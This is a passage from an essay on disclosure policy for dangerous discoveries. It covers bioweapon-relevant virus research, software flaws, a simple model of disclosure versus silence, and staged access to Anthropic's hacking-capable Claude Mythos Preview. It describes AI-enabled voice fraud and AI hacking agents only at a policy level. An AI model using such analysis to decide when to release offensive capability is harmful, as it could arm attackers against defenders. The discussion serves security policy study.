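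The case for openness depends mostly on the government's advantage in research. Shapiro and Siegel suggest judging a group's research ability by its size and whether it has a safe refuge. By those measures, al-Qaeda in Afghanistan was much more capable than the Weather Underground, a small American group of the 1970s that had to hide from the police. AI makes these measures less reliable, since a small group with ARTEX can examine hundreds of networks without a large staff or a refuge.

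### Few skilled attackers or many unskilled ones

The number of attackers who could use a piece of information can matter more than how dangerous the best of them are. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the only likely attackers are a few experts, people can safely share anything easy to discover, because the experts probably know it or soon will. But sharing even an easy discovery can be risky when there are many unskilled attackers, because many of them would never have made it themselves.

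In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) say the attackers who gain most from publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to discover it. In AI, a new insight mostly helps the most capable groups, while code and finished models help those with less skill or money.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication may help many attackers who are less capable than a hostile government. Researchers sometimes overlook these attackers when they defend publication by saying that such a government could have done the same work anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same result, because if every group reasoned that way, nobody would ever hold anything back. They suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow.

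The scale of the possible harm matters too. In 2001 Australian scientists who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had created a mousepox virus that killed many vaccinated mice. Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might make a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop.

Donohue defends the publication because it set other scientists to work on the problem. In November 2003 Saint Louis University announced an effective medical defence against a similar but even deadlier virus. She argues this would have taken longer, or not happened at all, without the attention the paper attracted. Lewis and colleagues think the case for publishing had to be unusually strong, because vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation and the experiment supplied much of what an attacker would need to know. One of the scientists later said the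 work should never have begun.

The defence that followed is good evidence that publication had a benefit. Neither that defence nor the absence of an attack so far shows that the benefit was worth the risk, because a small chance of a catastrophe can outweigh an almost certain benefit.

In 2011 scientists made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between mammals in the laboratory. Publishing the mutations could help someone build a dangerous virus, but withholding them could make it harder to notice the same changes in wild birds. The natural threat was serious, since more than half of the 860 people with confirmed infections between 2003 and early 2018 had died. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature among the adversaries. Unlike a human attacker, a natural virus can't use a scientific paper, so publication helps only the people trying to stop it.

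### Why software may be a special case

Many AI researchers have borrowed their views on disclosure from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, but at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Two students soon built and released their own version to show that withholding OpenAI's was pointless. One of them argued that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw.

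Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with software flaws is misleading. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of people. Few other weaknesses are so easy to repair. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, and somebody would have had to change the locks in each building by hand.

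Attackers who use AI often exploit ordinary human habits, which are even harder to change. Criminals have used an artificial voice to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The trick works because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no software update can change.

Software that detects AI-generated material may help, but attackers can adapt to it. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes false news articles, found that once a detector had removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Monitoring telephone calls for artificial voices would be expensive, invade privacy, and sometimes flag genuine callers.

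Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They are somewhat too optimistic about software, because many organisations don't install available patches, as WannaCry showed. Their contrast between AI and software also applies less to AI-driven hacking than to voice fraud, because hackers' AI agents mostly exploit flaws and careless settings that defenders can fix, although thousands may need fixing at once.

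### A simple calculation

A highly simplified calculation can combine these factors. Suppose a weakness takes *R* months to repair, and repair begins only when somebody discloses the weakness or attackers first use it. After disclosure, attackers need *a* months to prepare. Without disclosure, they would find the weakness with probability π. Publicity multiplies the number of attackers by *m*.

Disclosure exposes defenders to *m* times the usual number of attackers for *R* − *a* months. Silence exposes them to the usual number for *R* months, but only with probability π. If harm is proportional to the number of attackers and the months of exposure, disclosure is better when

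*m*(*R* − *a*) < π*R*

In these examples, attackers need one month to prepare and have a 90% chance of finding the weakness themselves:

| Months to repair | Attackers after publicity | Harm from disclosure | Harm from silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Same number | 5 | 5.4 | Disclosure |
| 6 | Twice as many | 10 | 5.4 | Silence |
| 60 | Same number | 59 | 54 | Silence |

In the first case, disclosure is only slightly better, and an 8% increase in attackers would cancel its advantage. Even if publicity attracts no new attackers, disclosure is better only when the repair takes less than *a*/(1 − π) months, which is ten months here.

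Weaker adversaries mostly affect *m*. Suppose ten skilled attackers are likely to find the weakness anyway, and a published method lets 90 unskilled attackers join them. The number of attackers grows tenfold, so *m* is ten, and the harm from disclosure in the first case rises from 5 to 50.

Private notice can avoid much of this harm. If the maker learns of the weakness five months before the public does, a six-month repair has one month left at publication. Attackers need a month to prepare, so the exposure falls to zero, however many the news attracts. This assumes no attacker learns of the weakness during the five months. For the 60-month repair, the same notice reduces the harm only from 59 to 54, which is no better than silence.

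The calculation understates the harm from silence in one respect, because the first attack may go unnoticed. The zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied lasted about ten months on average before disclosure. Adding ten hidden months to the second case raises the harm from silence to 0.9 × 16, or 14.4, so disclosure is better even with twice as many attackers. But most of those attacks reached few computers. If hidden attacks do only a tenth as much harm each month, the harm from silence is 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, and silence is again the better choice.

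Donohue's objection would also change the numbers. An owner who ignores a weakness until the public complains may take much longer than *R* months to repair it, even after the first attack. The repair time therefore depends partly on whether the weakness is publicized, but the formula treats it as fixed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme that uses the model to protect important software. Only selected organisations could use the model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple and CrowdStrike among them, and describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access, because defenders get a capability that others don't.

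Anthropic had publicly explained that such hacking was possible and why it mattered, but withheld the tool. It also gave some technical details, such as how the model had combined four flaws to attack a web browser. It didn't expect the restriction to work for long, warning in a passage Willison quotes that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

Claude Mythos Preview was a real advance in writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen hacking tests and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

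It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so much of the increase may have come from people searching harder. In curl, a widely used program library that people had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A security company reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

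Project Glasswing may therefore have partly closed an adoption overhang, since earlier models could probably have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. For the same reason, the announcement could have helped attackers who never got access to Mythos Preview, by persuading them that the models they already had were worth trying.

Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 more organisations would join. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* covered a critical review by VulnCheck, which had checked Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the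 software's maintainers.

By that count, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws. The true share may be higher, because somebody has to update the list after each repair. The count also doesn't measure how many users have installed the patches. Still, the gap suggests that repair had become the slow step. Privately notifying maintainers keeps the number of attackers down, but it gives lasting protection only if maintainers have the time and staff to fix the flaws.

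It is harder to tell whether the announcement sped up attackers. Epoch AI's review measures what the models can do, not how attackers reacted to the news. Many attackers in the autumn wave used cheap DeepSeek models, so they didn't need Mythos Preview. The announcement might still have encouraged someone to build or try a framework. The timing doesn't show whether it did, because ARTEX, better open-weight models and a public warning from the Five Eyes all appeared between the announcement and the wave.

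Records from before and after 7 April would be more useful. If work on ARTEX and Cairn began before that date, the idea can't have come from the announcement. A sudden rise in discussion of AI agents on criminal forums in the following days would suggest that the announcement had reached attackers, especially if they mentioned Mythos Preview as their reason for trying an agent.

### Choosing how much to disclose

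Someone who discovers a dangerous weakness or builds a dangerous tool can choose between several degrees of disclosure:

| Option | When it is most useful | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Repair is impossible or very slow, and attackers are unlikely to find out | Attackers find out anyway, and defenders are unprepared |
| Private notice | One company or agency can make the repair | It does nothing, or the news leaks |
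| Delayed publication | The repair needs a deadline | Attackers find the weakness first |
| Partial publication | Defenders can act on a warning without the method | Skilled attackers work out the rest |
| Staged access | Defenders need a powerful tool before attackers get it | Small organisations wait longest, and attackers may steal access |
| Full publication | Attackers already know the method, or defenders need help from many people | Unskilled attackers join in |

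Keeping a weakness secret makes sense when nobody can repair it and attackers are unlikely to discover it. Secrecy is a poor choice when many people could find the weakness independently. The secret can also be stolen, as happened with EternalBlue, which the Shadow Brokers leaked.

For an ordinary software flaw, it is usually better to start by privately notifying whoever can fix it and setting a publication date. The date provides the pressure that Donohue wants. The delay should vary with how long the repair takes and how likely attackers are to find the flaw in the meantime. If attackers are already using the flaw, waiting mainly helps them.

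Delay and partial publication can work outside software too. In 1984 members of a religious cult in Oregon poisoned 751 people with *Salmonella*. Boyd reports that officials, fearing copycats, asked a medical journal not to describe the method for twelve years, and its editors agreed. Doctors could learn to recognise such an outbreak without instructions for causing one. But partial publication gives less protection against experts, who may need only a hint.

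Staged access is useful when defenders also need the dangerous tool. Its success depends on whom the developer lets in and when. A large company can search its own software with the new model, while a small hospital may have to wait for its suppliers to release patches. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access for qualified security professionals. Admitting more people spreads the benefit but also gives thieves more accounts to steal.

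Full publication makes the most sense when attackers would learn little from it and it would allow defenders to help who otherwise could not. Publishing a finished attack tool rarely meets both conditions, since defenders can often test a repair with a harmless demonstration instead.

All these choices affect how much time defenders have. In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposed that society should use "adaptation buffers", the periods between when an ability first appears in the most advanced AI models and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Staged access gives selected defenders a tool to use during that time, but it can't stop other developers from building their own.

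The buffer after the announcement of Mythos Preview was probably short. If open-weight models were about four months behind, their average lag in 2026, they would have reached its April level by August. On private tests the lag was eight to ten months, which would mean they caught up between December 2026 and February 2027. Both estimates are rough, because they come from general tests and Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. Once attackers can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they can search the same software for flaws its maintainers have not yet fixed.
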